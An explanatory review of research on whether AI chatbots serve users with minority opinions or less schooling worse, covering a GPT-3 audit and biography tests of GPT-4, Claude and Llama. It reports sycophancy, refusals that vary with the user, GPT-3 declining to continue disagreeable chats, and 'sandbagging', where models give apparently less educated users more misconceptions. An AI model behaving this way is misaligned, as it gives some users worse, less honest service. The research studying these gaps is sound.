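# How AI chatbots serve users with minority opinions or less formal education, and why users give up on them

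## Who the minority users are and what counts as worse service

Researchers have begun to ask whether AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini serve everyone equally well. Most of this research compares users by race or gender. A smaller part compares them by opinion and formal education, and several of those studies report a service gap, which is a difference in what groups get from the same chatbot. Other researchers look at similar numbers and doubt that the chatbot treats anyone differently. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "minority" and "worse service" can each mean several things.

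### How a chatbot comes to answer as it does

A chatbot starts out as a language model, a program that a developer trains on a huge quantity of text until it is good at predicting the next word. Such a model can continue any text, but it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. To make it a better assistant, the developer adds preference training. People, or sometimes another model, compare candidate answers and mark the better one, and the developer adjusts the model to produce the preferred kind of answer more often. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, call RLHF a main ingredient of modern language models but also "far from foolproof".

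The best-documented side effect is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to believe or want to hear. A sycophantic model repeats a user's mistake, echoes their politics, or withdraws a correct answer because they objected. Refusal, where the model declines to answer, is a different behaviour. Developers want some refusals, such as when someone asks how to build a weapon. Refusal becomes a problem when a model answers a harmless question for one person but refuses to answer the same question for another.

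A chatbot can infer who is asking only from what users state about themselves, what the product has stored from earlier chats, and the way they write. Dialect, grammar and vocabulary are implicit signals, which can reveal a person's background even if the person never states it. To study explicit statements, researchers use a biography test, in which they put a short description of an invented user before a question, swap in a different description, and compare the answers. Poole-Dayan and colleagues ran one on GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3, which newer models have long since replaced.

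### A minority of what?

Users are in an opinion minority on an issue when the share of people who hold their view, in the population or in the sample under study, is below a threshold the researcher chooses.

On climate change, the size of the minority depends on which answers a poll offers and whom one counts. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), by climate communication researchers at Yale and George Mason universities, found in an April 2026 survey that 59% of Americans think global warming is mostly human-caused, while 27% think it is mostly due to natural changes. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (2026) used a March 2026 survey with different answer options, in which 48% chose human activity, 22% natural patterns and 12% "no solid evidence" of warming, while 17% were not sure. The view held by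 almost all climate scientists therefore has a majority in the first survey but falls just short of one in the second. In the Pew survey, doubters make up 12% if they include only people who see no solid evidence of warming, and 34% if they also include those who attribute it to natural patterns.

A user belongs to an opinion minority only on a particular issue, so their status can change when the conversation moves to another subject. In June, Gallup (2026) found that 45% of Americans had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in the police, 34% had some, and 20% had very little. Someone who blames humans for warming and has very little confidence in the police is therefore in the majority on the first issue, at least in the April poll, and in a minority of 20% on the second. Such a mix of views is not unusual. *Beyond Red vs. Blue* (Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues, 2026) sorted 10,357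 US adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about political values, and the five groups with mixed values together make up most of the public. The largest group, at 18%, leans Democratic but is more supportive of police powers than the groups to its left.

The choice of cutoff can stretch the word "minority" further. In an audit of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, online workers chatted with it about climate change or Black Lives Matter (BLM, the movement against racism and police violence towards Black people), and the researchers counted the least supportive quarter of participants on each issue as the opinion minority. This method puts about a quarter of the sample in the minority whatever the participants think. If nearly all of them support the movement, the minority will be mostly lukewarm supporters. Horowitz, Cox and Hurst (2025), in *Views of Race, Policing and Black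 Lives Matter*, found that 52% of US adults supported BLM and 45% opposed it, so opponents were a minority only in being the smaller of two large groups. Among Republicans, supporters were the minority, at 22%.

An education minority consists of users with less formal education than most of the sample studied, and here the choice of sample matters even more. About 82% of the audit's participants had at least a bachelor's degree, so people without one were the minority. They are the majority in US metropolitan areas, where 37.8% of adults aged 25 and over had a degree in the years 2020 to 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Data Show Large Gains in Educational Attainment* (2026). Online survey workers are also more likely than other Americans to have used a chatbot. *Attention to Non-Adopters* (Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues, 2025) put the share of US online workers who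 had never used one at 5%, at a time when 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT. Findings about online workers without degrees therefore describe people who are at ease with computers, and may not apply to a warehouse worker who has never opened a chatbot. A biography test has no human participants and represents the less educated user with a few sentences of text, some of it machine-written.

Schooling is also different from AI fluency, the skill of using AI, which includes refining a request that went badly and checking an answer before relying on it. A school-leaver who uses a chatbot every day can be more fluent than a professor. If graduates get better results, part of the reason may be that they practise using AI more.

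People with less formal education and people who doubt human-caused warming are overlapping but distinct groups. Pew Research Center found that 90% of Democrats with a postgraduate degree attribute warming mostly to human activity, compared with 63% of Democrats with a high school diploma or less. Among Republicans, the figure is about one in five at every level of education. If a study pooled the two groups, it would be hard to tell which one its result applied to.

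### Five meanings of good service

Researchers who report a service gap have usually measured one or two of five things.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, usually on questions with a known answer. The refusal rate is the share of questions the model declines to answer. Tone covers warmth, negativity and condescension, which researchers judge by reading the replies or counting words. Task success is whether users did what they came to do. Reported experience is what users say afterwards in a survey, such as how satisfied they were or whether they would continue. Each of these survey answers is called a user experience rating.

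Refusals can lower a model's accuracy score even when the answers it gives are no worse. Poole-Dayan and colleagues marked each response as correct, incorrect or refused, and calculated accuracy as correct responses divided by total responses. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right scores 90%. If it refuses one in ten questions and gets 90% of the rest right, it scores 81%.

A chatbot can be accurate, warm and highly rated and still fail a user. Ray, an invented user, left school at sixteen and wants to recover money that his employer withheld from his last pay cheque. In a warm tone, the chatbot explains the relevant rule correctly and agrees that the employer has behaved badly, but it declines to draft a letter and suggests a lawyer, whom Ray can't afford. Ray never writes the letter or recovers the money, but he gives the conversation five stars because he feels that somebody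 is finally on his side. If the chatbot had instead told him curtly that half of the deduction was lawful, then drafted a letter that got the other half back, it would have served him better, but he might have given it two stars.

Ratings also diverge from other measures in real cases. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments with 1,604 participants, who rated sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. The same replies made them less inclined to act considerately towards others. So a rating, high or low, is weak evidence of whether a chatbot helped anyone. A low rating still deserves some weight because, unlike an accuracy score on exam questions, it comes from the person who was supposed to benefit, and it is probably some indication of whether that person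 will return.

The biography test measured accuracy, refusals and tone, but involved no real users. The GPT-3 audit had thousands of real users and relied mainly on their ratings and on the wording of the replies. Neither study measured task success, which is arguably what most people want from a chatbot.

### When a gap becomes a harm

A difference between groups is not necessarily a problem. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks on the harms algorithms cause and sorted those harms into five types. One type, quality-of-service harm, occurs when a system performs disproportionately badly for certain groups. Their clearest example is speech recognition, where one study found 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers.

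Shelby and colleagues describe three forms of this harm. Alienation is the annoyance, disappointment or anger of using a product that seems made for someone else. Increased labour is the extra effort some people must make to get the same result, such as changing how they speak so that the software understands them. Service or benefit loss is what users lose because the product works poorly. Increased labour is easy to overlook in chatbots because an accuracy score for the final answers is the same whether a user gets a correct answer at the first attempt or after rewriting the question four times.

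Shelby and colleagues list disability, ethnicity, gender identity and race as example categories. Education is not among them but fits easily, because a chatbot that gives worse answers to people who left school early is failing in the same way. Opinion is harder to fit. The definition requires that the system underperform and that the underperformance cause the alienation. A person who thinks the planet isn't warming may well feel annoyed and unwelcome after getting a civil and correct reply saying that it is, but it isn't clear that the system has underperformed. If the reply is also ruder or vaguer than the one other people get, the case for calling it a harm is much stronger.

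Unequal access concerns who can use a chatbot at all, whereas a quality-of-service harm affects people who already use one. Shelby and colleagues also separate out allocative harm, in which a system withholds information, opportunities or resources from people in areas such as housing, employment and health care. A program that wrongly screens out a job applicant does allocative harm. If it instead garbles the applicant's speech in a video interview, that is a quality-of-service harm, though the applicant may also lose the job as a result. The categories overlap in other ways too. Poole-Dayan and colleagues treat an unequal supply of reliable information as an allocative harm, and Zhou and colleagues argue that access to chatbots depends mainly on whether people find them usable and relevant, and much less on whether they are physically available. On that view, a person doesn't have access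 to a chatbot that works badly enough for them. Researchers still need the distinction, because they can measure a service gap only among people who use the chatbot, and the people it served worst may have stopped using it.

### Leaving, quitting and never starting

The word "abandonment" is ambiguous unless one specifies what the person stopped doing. Somebody who closes a chat after two messages has abandoned a conversation, but they may have left because they were disgusted, because the second message contained exactly what they needed, or because something unrelated interrupted them. Some conversations also go wrong without the user complaining, rephrasing, or perhaps even noticing the error. A count of angry messages will miss these invisible failures.

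Abandoning the tool is a much bigger step, and researchers can't establish it from records of single conversations. They have to follow the same person over time or ask them. People may quit one chatbot for a competitor, which suggests a problem with that product but not with chatbots in general.

Non-adopters have never or hardly ever used a chatbot, so they have little or nothing to give up. Zhou and colleagues apply the term to people who use chatbots once every couple of months or never. This definition suits their aim of learning what such people would need, but it doesn't separate people who quit from people who never started. Someone who tried a chatbot for a month, found it useless and now opens it twice a year falls into the same group as someone who has never seen one. Zhou and colleagues also draw on an older distinction between voluntary and involuntary non-use. Voluntary non-users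 have looked at the technology and don't want it, while involuntary non-users would like to use it but have nobody to show them how. Only involuntary non-use suggests that something is wrong with the service.

### Three readings of the gap

Some researchers conclude that the same model gives less accurate or colder answers, or is less willing to answer, when it has cues that a person has little schooling or an unpopular opinion. Sceptics attribute the difference to the users' own wording and skill, or to artificial tests that create the gap they are meant to measure. A third view, which applies only to opinions, is that when a question has a well-established answer, an accurate chatbot may displease people who reject that answer, and would serve them worse if it avoided displeasing them.

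## The case that chatbots converse worse with opinion and education minorities

The main evidence from real users comes from *Conversational AI and equity through assessing GPT-3's communication with diverse social groups* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, *Scientific Reports*, 2024). In this audit, 3,290 people chatted with GPT-3 about climate change or Black Lives Matter and then answered questions about the experience. People with minority opinions and people with less formal education liked the chat less than everyone else did. But the people with minority opinions also moved further towards the majority view, so it isn't obvious that GPT-3 served them badly.

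Chen and colleagues took their standard of fair treatment from deliberative democracy, a school of political theory that judges a public discussion by who takes part and how well they listen and respond to one another. Under their framework, an auditor recruits users of varied backgrounds and opinions and compares how much each group enjoys the chat and learns from it. The auditor also compares how the chatbot talks to each group, including whether it gives reasons and how positive it sounds. In the interview *Is generative AI biased?*, Chen explains that she prefers "equity" to "bias" because a system can treat people badly in one respect and well in another.

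### How the audit worked

Between December 2021 and February 2022, the researchers recruited 4,240 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. They discarded 950 who failed attention checks or stayed completely off the subject, such as by typing random words. Removing these people improved the data if they were just rushing through a paid task, but if they typed nonsense because GPT-3 annoyed them, the study excluded some of the worst experiences and the gaps it reports are too small.

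The audit had three stages. In the first, participants filled in a survey about their age, income, race, gender, education, politics and experience with chatbots. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two topics and measured their attitude to it on a scale from 1 to 5. The climate questions covered whether climate change is real, whether humans cause it and whether it does harm. The BLM questions covered whether participants supported the movement and thought it necessary.

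In the second stage, participants chatted with text-davinci-001, then the most capable version of GPT-3. The researchers gave the model no instructions about either topic, so participants had to bring it up themselves. Each person had to complete six to twelve rounds of one message and one reply. Together they completed 26,211 rounds, about eight per person.

In the third stage, participants answered the attitude questions again and rated the experience on five scales, each made up of several statements. Chen, Shao and colleagues (2022) list the statements in *A critical appraisal of equity in conversational AI*, an early version of the same study. Participants rated whether the chatbot was natural, friendly, humanlike and smart. The satisfaction scale covered qualities such as whether the conversation was understandable and fun, and the learning scale covered whether it had helped them learn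 the topic quickly and feel more confident about it. The last two scales measured whether they wanted to continue and whether they would recommend the chatbot to others.

### How much less the opinion minority liked it

For each topic, the opinion minority was the quarter of participants who were least supportive at the start, roughly 400 people. The table shows the difference between their scores and those of the other participants, in points on the 1-to-5 scale.

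| Scale | Climate change | Black Lives Matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the chatbot | −0.32 | −0.30 |
| Satisfaction | −0.42 | −0.54 |
| Learning | −0.75 (median) | −0.77 |
| Intention to continue | −0.61 | −0.91 |
| Intention to recommend | −0.69 | −0.94 |

All but one of these figures are coefficients from an ordinary regression, which estimates how the average score differs between two groups when other differences are held constant. The exception is the climate figure for learning, which compares medians and comes from the early version. In the climate chats, the regression predicts that someone in the opinion minority will score 0.61 points lower on intention to continue than someone outside it who matches them on age, income, education, race, gender, experience with chatbots, and the length and emotional tone of what they typed. Gaps this large would very rarely arise by chance in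 a sample of this size.

Most participants were either very pleased or very displeased, so the gap of 0.61 points mostly reflects a larger share of displeased people in the minority, rather than a slightly lower score from each person. If every pleased person scored 4.5 and every displeased person scored 1.5, a gap of 0.61 would mean about 20 more displeased people per hundred in the minority. The gap of 0.91 on BLM would mean about 30 more.

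Scores were bunched at both ends, which can make an average misleading, so the researchers also compared the groups at different points in the range. On learning from the climate chats, the minority scored 1.02 points lower than the majority at the 25th percentile, 0.75 lower at the median and 0.48 lower at the 75th. The groups' satisfied users were therefore fairly close, but the minority's dissatisfied users were much more dissatisfied than the majority's.

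The university's news release, *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change, Black Lives Matter* (Barncard, 2024), put the gap at half a point or more. That fits most of the table but overstates the gap in the rating of the chatbot, which was about 0.3 points on both topics. People in the opinion minority found GPT-3 only a little less friendly or smart than others did, but they were much less willing to keep talking to it or recommend it. They may have objected more to what the chat offered them than to the chatbot's manner.

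Intention to continue is also an imperfect measure of whether people give up on a chatbot. Participants could not leave before the sixth round, so the audit recorded only what they said they would do, not whether they quit. The scale also combines willingness to continue this dialogue with willingness to use the chatbot frequently in daily life, and a person might be tired of arguing about BLM but still want help with recipes. The six-round minimum may itself have annoyed people who would normally have left after two. Some participants wrote that they would not use the system again if a chat left them dissatisfied, but that is also only a statement of intent.

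The lowest-quarter cutoff makes the results hard to apply to any recognisable group. Chen and colleagues describe the lowest quarter as climate deniers or doubters and people who did not support BLM, and their abstract gives "racists" as an example of an opinion minority. But they also note that average agreement about climate change was high in their sample, so the lowest quarter may include some lukewarm believers. If displeasure grows with disagreement, including them would make the gap smaller than it would be for firm deniers alone. In the interview, Chen puts opinion minorities at 10 to 15% of all participants. That is probably consistent with the cutoff, because half the participants discussed each topic, and a quarter of a half is 12.5%.

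### The education gap is narrower

On climate change, the education minority responded less favorably on three of the five scales. They gave the chatbot lower ratings, felt they had learned less and were less inclined to continue. When describing the BLM results, Chen and colleagues single out only the opinion minority, though they later write that both groups had much worse experiences on both issues. The evidence for an education gap is therefore strongest on climate change, and it seems weaker than the evidence for an opinion gap.

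The education minority were participants without a bachelor's degree, as the methods section defines them. The results section and Chen, in the interview, describe them as people with "a high school degree or below", but the results section also puts them at 17.78% of the sample, which is everyone without a bachelor's degree. Unless nobody in the sample had a two-year degree or had left college without finishing, the group included more than people who stopped at high school. It had about 585 members, or fewer than 300 per topic if they divided evenly. People who left school at sixteen may have been a small part of the group, so a finding about the whole group can't show how GPT-3 suits them.

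The researchers found no significant gap between white and non-white participants, or between men and women. Too small a group can't explain why a gap appeared for education but not for race, because the non-white group, at about 21% of the sample, was larger than the education minority. But grouping all non-white participants together may have hidden differences among them. The lack of a significant gap also means only that any difference was too small or too variable for the audit to detect.

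These comparisons hold opinion constant, so the education gap doesn't arise simply because less educated participants were more likely to doubt climate change. Other differences could still contribute, such as general trust in technology, which isn't in the published list of controls. The list does include chatbot experience, but that doesn't guarantee AI fluency.

### GPT-3 wrote differently to different people

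A lower rating might come from differences in the users or in the replies they received. To examine the replies, the researchers used structural topic modelling, a statistical method that finds themes in a large body of text from words that tend to occur together, and estimates how common each theme is for each group of users. They also used LIWC, a program that counts words from fixed lists, such as words for positive or negative emotions.

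On climate change, GPT-3 gave the opinion minority external links more often. With the education minority, it more often gave reasons and mentioned scientific research. On Black Lives Matter (BLM), it did the opposite. With both minorities, it was more likely to state a preference or decline to continue without giving a reason. In one typical reply, it suggested not discussing the subject because it was "a matter we truly disagree on".

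The polite refusal comes closer than anything else in the audit to service that is worse regardless of how participants felt. A participant who raises doubts about BLM can consider and answer an argument, but a refusal gives them nothing to respond to. The climate replies are harder to judge, because some people with less schooling may have welcomed an explanation backed by research, while others may have felt lectured.

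The differences in tone are less clear than the article's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, GPT-3 used more negative expressions with both minorities. In the detailed results, the education minority got longer replies with fewer positive words in the climate chats, and the opinion minority got longer replies with more negative words in the BLM chats. Using fewer positive words isn't the same as using more negative ones, and neither shows that GPT-3 was rude, because word counts can't distinguish a hostile reply from a civil one about a grim subject. The environmental magazine Grist reported that GPT-3 talked about destructive effects of climate change, such as drought and rising seas, with conservatives and less educated users, and about eating less meat or cycling with people who accepted the science.

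Accuracy doesn't seem to have been the problem, at least on climate change. Grist reported that 2% of GPT-3's climate replies contradicted accepted facts. With so few errors, there is little room for a large accuracy gap between groups, though there could be a small one.

The tone of the replies may have caused part of the gap in ratings, but the evidence is only correlational. Participants who got longer replies and more positive words tended to report better experiences, while those who got more negative words tended to feel they had learned less and to be less willing to continue or recommend the chatbot. Length doesn't help explain the gap, because the minorities got longer replies and still liked the chats less. In the abstract of the early version, the researchers wrote that they had "traced" the gaps in experience to differences in conversation. The published abstract rightly drops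 that claim, since two separate correlations aren't enough to show that one thing led to another. A participant who was already unhappy may have written something negative, received a negative reply and then given the same low rating they would have given anyway.

### Possible causes

Chen and colleagues suggest two sources for the differences in GPT-3's replies. The model may have picked up habits from the internet text it was trained on, such as giving long explanations of complicated social issues. The second source, which they consider more important, is the users' own writing. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, so a participant who wrote in a negative tone was likely to get a negative reply. In an exploratory analysis, they found that the emotional tone of the replies generally reflected that of the participants' messages.

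If mirroring explains the tone, GPT-3 mirrored everyone in the same way, and its replies differed because the groups wrote differently. It would not have needed to identify anyone as a doubter or a school-leaver. This may not console the person reading the reply, but it changes what a developer would have to fix.

Mirroring probably doesn't explain the whole gap in ratings, because the gap remains when the regressions hold constant how much participants wrote and how many positive and negative words they used. This adjustment is imperfect because participants' later messages were partly reactions to GPT-3's earlier replies. If the model put someone in a bad mood in the second round and it showed in their writing in the third, holding their wording constant removes some of the harm the study was trying to measure. So the true gap could be larger than the one in the table.

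The article also offers cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when they meet ideas that conflict with their own, as an explanation for the opinion minority's results. A participant who doubts climate change reads a case for it and dislikes the experience, but still shifts a little. This would explain both the low ratings and the change in attitude. If so, the most uncomfortable people in the minority should have changed most, but the article doesn't report a test of this. The explanation works poorly for the education minority, who rated the climate chats lower than graduates with similar opinions did.

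Another possible explanation is that some participants already disliked chatbots, or disliked being asked about BLM, and would have rated any conversation poorly. The audit can't rule this out because every participant discussed one of two contentious subjects. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a study of 4,088 conversations about policy questions, included a control group that talked to the model about travel. A similar group would have let Chen and colleagues check whether climate doubters also disliked talking to GPT-3 about travel.

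### How far the chats changed minds

On the 1-to-5 attitude scale, the opinion minority moved 0.20 points (5% of the scale's range) further than the majority towards accepting climate change, and 0.12 points further towards supporting BLM. The education minority moved 0.07 points further than graduates on climate change and no further on BLM. The researchers called these shifts "knowledge gain" in the early version and attitude change in the published article. The second term is more accurate, because a person can become more supportive of a movement without learning anything about it.

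Chen and colleagues see a dilemma for designers, since the people who enjoyed the chat least seem to have got the most out of it. "We don't always want to make the users happy," Chen said in the university's release. Whether such displeasure counts as a failure of service is a separate question, and it only arises if the chat changed the minority more than the majority. The audit is weak evidence that it did, because there was no control group that filled in both surveys without chatting in between.

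The difficulty is regression to the mean. Every survey score contains some noise, because people misread a question, click the wrong box or answer in a bad mood. People whose scores are lowered by noise are more likely to land in the lowest quarter, and when they answer again, the error usually doesn't repeat. The lowest quarter's average score will therefore rise even if no one has changed their mind, and the average for the rest will fall slightly.

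An illustration shows how large the effect can be. Assume that attitudes follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution and that retest reliability is 0.88, meaning that two surveys taken with nothing in between would correlate at 0.88. In a normal distribution the average member of the lowest quarter is 1.27 standard deviations below the mean, and the average of everyone else is 0.42 above it. On the second survey each group's distance from the mean should shrink to 88% of what it was. The lowest quarter goes from −1.27 to −1.12, a rise of about 0.15, while the rest go from 0.42 to 0.37, a fall of about 0.05. The gain of the lowest quarter relative to the rest is

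(1 − 0.88) × (1.27 + 0.42) ≈ 0.20 standard deviations,

with no persuasion at all. If one standard deviation is a full point on the attitude scale, that equals the whole climate difference of 0.20 points. If it is 0.6 points, it equals the BLM difference of 0.12.

These figures are illustrative and can't be used to correct the audit's results. The 0.88 comes from the top of the range that Chen and colleagues report for internal consistency, or how well the attitude questions agree with one another in a single survey. Reliability between two surveys half an hour apart might be higher, because people remember what they answered. At 0.95, the artefact shrinks to less than 0.09 standard deviations. The real scores also leaned heavily towards agreement instead of following a bell curve. Participants who began at 5, most of whom were in the majority, had no room to rise.

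None of the controls listed in the article, such as age, income and chatbot experience, corrects for regression to the mean. The researchers could have accounted for it with a group that took both surveys without discussing the topic, or by measuring attitudes twice before the chat and using the first measurement only to sort people into groups.

Regression to the mean can't explain all of the change. On its own it would make the majority slightly less supportive, but Chen and colleagues report that the majority became more supportive too. The share of participants' messages that expressed support also rose from about 20% to 25% during the chats, according to a classifier trained on messages the researchers had labelled by hand. So something else increased support in general, perhaps GPT-3's arguments or participants' guesses about which answer a university would like. The claim that the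 opinion minority moved further than the majority is still doubtful. Regression is less likely to explain the 0.07 points for the education minority, because the researchers didn't select that group by its attitude score, but 0.07 points is less than 2% of the scale.

Later researchers have separated persuasion from drift. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* randomly assigned 1,947 people with some reservation about climate change or climate action to a chat about that reservation, a chat about something irrelevant, or an irrelevant chat followed by a standard text on the scientific consensus. Any drift in the scores should appear in all three groups, so any further change in the first group is the effect of discussing the reservation.

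*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models (2026)* tests whether the firmest believers change their beliefs most. Its two experiments covered conspiracy theories about the attacks on Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk. Both compared a debunking chat with an irrelevant one and adjusted for each person's starting score. In the Trump experiment, the effect of the debunking chat did not depend on how strongly people had believed the theory. In the Kirk experiment, it was somewhat stronger for those who had believed the theory more. People furthest from the accepted view may therefore really shift more in some cases, but this is not a general rule.

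The audit's second survey came straight after the chat, so even a real change of mind may have been brief. *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* describes two experiments in which climate sceptics, 949 in the first and 333 in the second, talked with ChatGPT. The first left them less confident in their sceptical views and somewhat more willing to act. Only the second reduced the scepticism itself, and that reduction was small and did not last. Six rounds worked no better than three, which casts some doubt on the idea that the audit's longer chats would have done more.

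### Would a current chatbot produce the same gap?

The audit tested GPT-3, which is now obsolete. ChatGPT already ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 when the article came out in January 2024, and developers have replaced those models several times since. When asked what they had hoped to hear, some participants complained about GPT-3's repetitive replies, and others about its disclaimers that it wasn't human or couldn't understand them. Current models have these faults much less often, so if the faults caused the education gap, the gap may have shrunk or disappeared. Nobody appears to have repeated the audit with real users and a model from 2025 or 2026, so its figures are not reliable estimates for the chatbots people use today.

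The closest recent test, *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), concerns disagreement. In the study, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans discussed a political issue of their choice with GPT-4.1. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to present itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. Participants were less satisfied when the chat went against partisan expectations, meaning that a chatbot from their own party disagreed with them or one from the other party agreed. Because the chats were randomly assigned, the drop can't be due to the sort of people who hold unpopular views. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of disagreement, since the chatbot took the participant's side in one of the two less satisfying kinds of chat.

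Disagreement may still explain much of the audit's opinion gap. GPT-3 mostly sided with the scientific consensus on climate change, so it contradicted doubters more often than believers. If it had sided with the doubters, the believers would presumably have given the low scores. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots (2026)*, a much smaller experiment, is consistent with this explanation. Participants trusted a balanced chatbot most, one that supported their view less, and one that opposed it least. Their ratings of communication quality did not differ significantly between the chatbots after correction for multiple tests. In the audit, too, people in the opinion minority marked GPT-3 down less for its manner than for whether they wanted to talk to it more.

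Users' expectations of a chatbot may matter as much as its replies. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities (2026)*, people who had been warned that the chatbot was politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Someone who already believes that AI companies lean against their politics could have the same suspicion without being warned. The audit's questions about chatbot experience would not have detected that suspicion.

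Much larger studies of recent models address a different question. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people in the United States and Britain sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once and chose the better one. Across 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The study did not sort people by education. Its method also can't show whether chatbots serve one group worse than others, because if every model served that group worse by the same amount, the group's ranking could still match everyone else's.

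There is some sign that recent models still respond differently to different kinds of people. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates (2026)*, models in simulated political debates conceded less to right-leaning users and to users who seemed less competent. Some of the users' messages came from real debates on Debate.org, but no live users took part, so the result concerns only how the models behave, not how users would rate the conversations.

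## The case that models answer worse when a user seems less educated

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues reported in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* that language models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed uneducated. They tested the models with biographies of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users, and called the effect sandbagging, or performing below one's ability. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024) summarise the idea in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* as a model possibly underperforming when the user seems unable to solve or check the task.

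The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test that targets common false beliefs. One question is what colour Greek and Roman statues were originally. Sculptors painted them bright colours, but many people picture white marble. A sandbagging model would tell a professor that the statues were painted, but tell someone who had left school early that they were white.

This first evidence was narrow. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that Perez's team used only one set of questions, tested models that weren't publicly available, and didn't report how the models scored when given no user biography. Without that baseline, a gap between the two users could mean either that the uneducated one got worse answers than usual or that the educated one got better ones. Vaugrante and colleagues add that Perez's team left too much out of its description of the method for anyone to repeat it exactly.

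An approximate replication in June 2024 tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on 750 reasoning tasks instead of misconceptions. Each kind of biography lowered accuracy by about 1% on average, and accuracy was 0.1% higher for the uneducated user than for the educated one. None of these differences was significant. The result is evidence against the idea that models generally give uneducated people worse answers. It is weaker evidence against the original claim, because most of the tasks had no popular false answer for a model to repeat.

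### How the MIT team ran its biography test

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, all at MIT, posted a broader test in 2024 and published it at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They tested three models from early 2024: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's much smaller Llama 3-8B. Each model answered all 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

The researchers used the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's text, to tell the model to pick one of the answer choices. They deliberately gave no guidance on what to do with the biography. In the control condition, the model got the question alone. They ran every experiment four times.

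The extended version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' paper gives the four main biographies. Dr. Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist from Boston who plays the violin. Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who apologises for her English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing, hunting, whittling and repairing old cars. Alexei, from a Russian village with "not much school there", also fishes and tinkers with cars. The researchers adapted Dr. Williams from Perez's study. GPT-4 wrote the others from prompts, and the prompt for someone like Jimmy specified a person who was "very uneducated". The less educated users in this study are therefore invented people with very little schooling, and the study sets no cutoff in years.

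The researchers used two more sets of biographies to try to separate the traits. For the matched-pair test, they wrote educated and less educated versions of an American's and an Iranian's biography, with the same hobbies and very similar wording. For a test of nationality, they took real biographies of PhD students from university websites, anonymised them, and used American, Iranian and Chinese versions under a male and a female name. They couldn't find suitable real biographies of less educated people, so they generated those with GPT-4.

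### Which users got fewer right answers

On TruthfulQA, all three models scored significantly lower for Jimmy and Alexei than without a biography. For GPT-4 and Llama, the drop was significant only on the 437 questions aimed at models' weak points, which fits the idea that models give less educated users more misconceptions. On SciQ, Claude again scored significantly lower for both men. Llama's drop was significant only for Alexei and only by a lenient standard (p < 0.1), and GPT-4's was not significant.

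The matched pairs give a better idea of what education itself contributes. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and test | No biography | American, educated | American, less educated | Iranian, educated | Iranian, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
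| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

On SciQ, Claude answered 69.3% of questions correctly for the less educated Iranian user and 94.8% for the educated one, a gap of 25.5 points. The gap between the two American users was 2.4 points. If less schooling alone had caused the drop, the Americans should have shown a similar gap, so the drop seems to require both less schooling and a foreign background.

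Even the 2.4 points are hard to attribute to education, because each cell in the table comes from a single biography. In the nationality test, Claude's TruthfulQA score fell by 3.4 points for both the educated Iranian and the less educated Chinese user when only the name changed from male to female. Changing a name can apparently move the score more than a lack of schooling did for the American.

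GPT-4 showed no significant difference in the matched pairs. Llama's results were mixed. On SciQ, it scored 12 to 23 points lower with every biography, educated or not, than without one, but 7 points higher for the less educated American than for the educated one. On TruthfulQA, it scored higher with a biography than without.

GPT-4 seems to treat users less equally in the nationality test. Its SciQ accuracy fell from 96.2% without a biography to between 93.1% and 94.1% for the six less educated users, but stayed within half a percentage point of 96.2% for the six educated users. However, PhD students wrote the educated biographies in this test and GPT-4 wrote the less educated ones, so the two groups differed in authorship as well as schooling. The drop disappeared in the matched pairs, which don't have that flaw.

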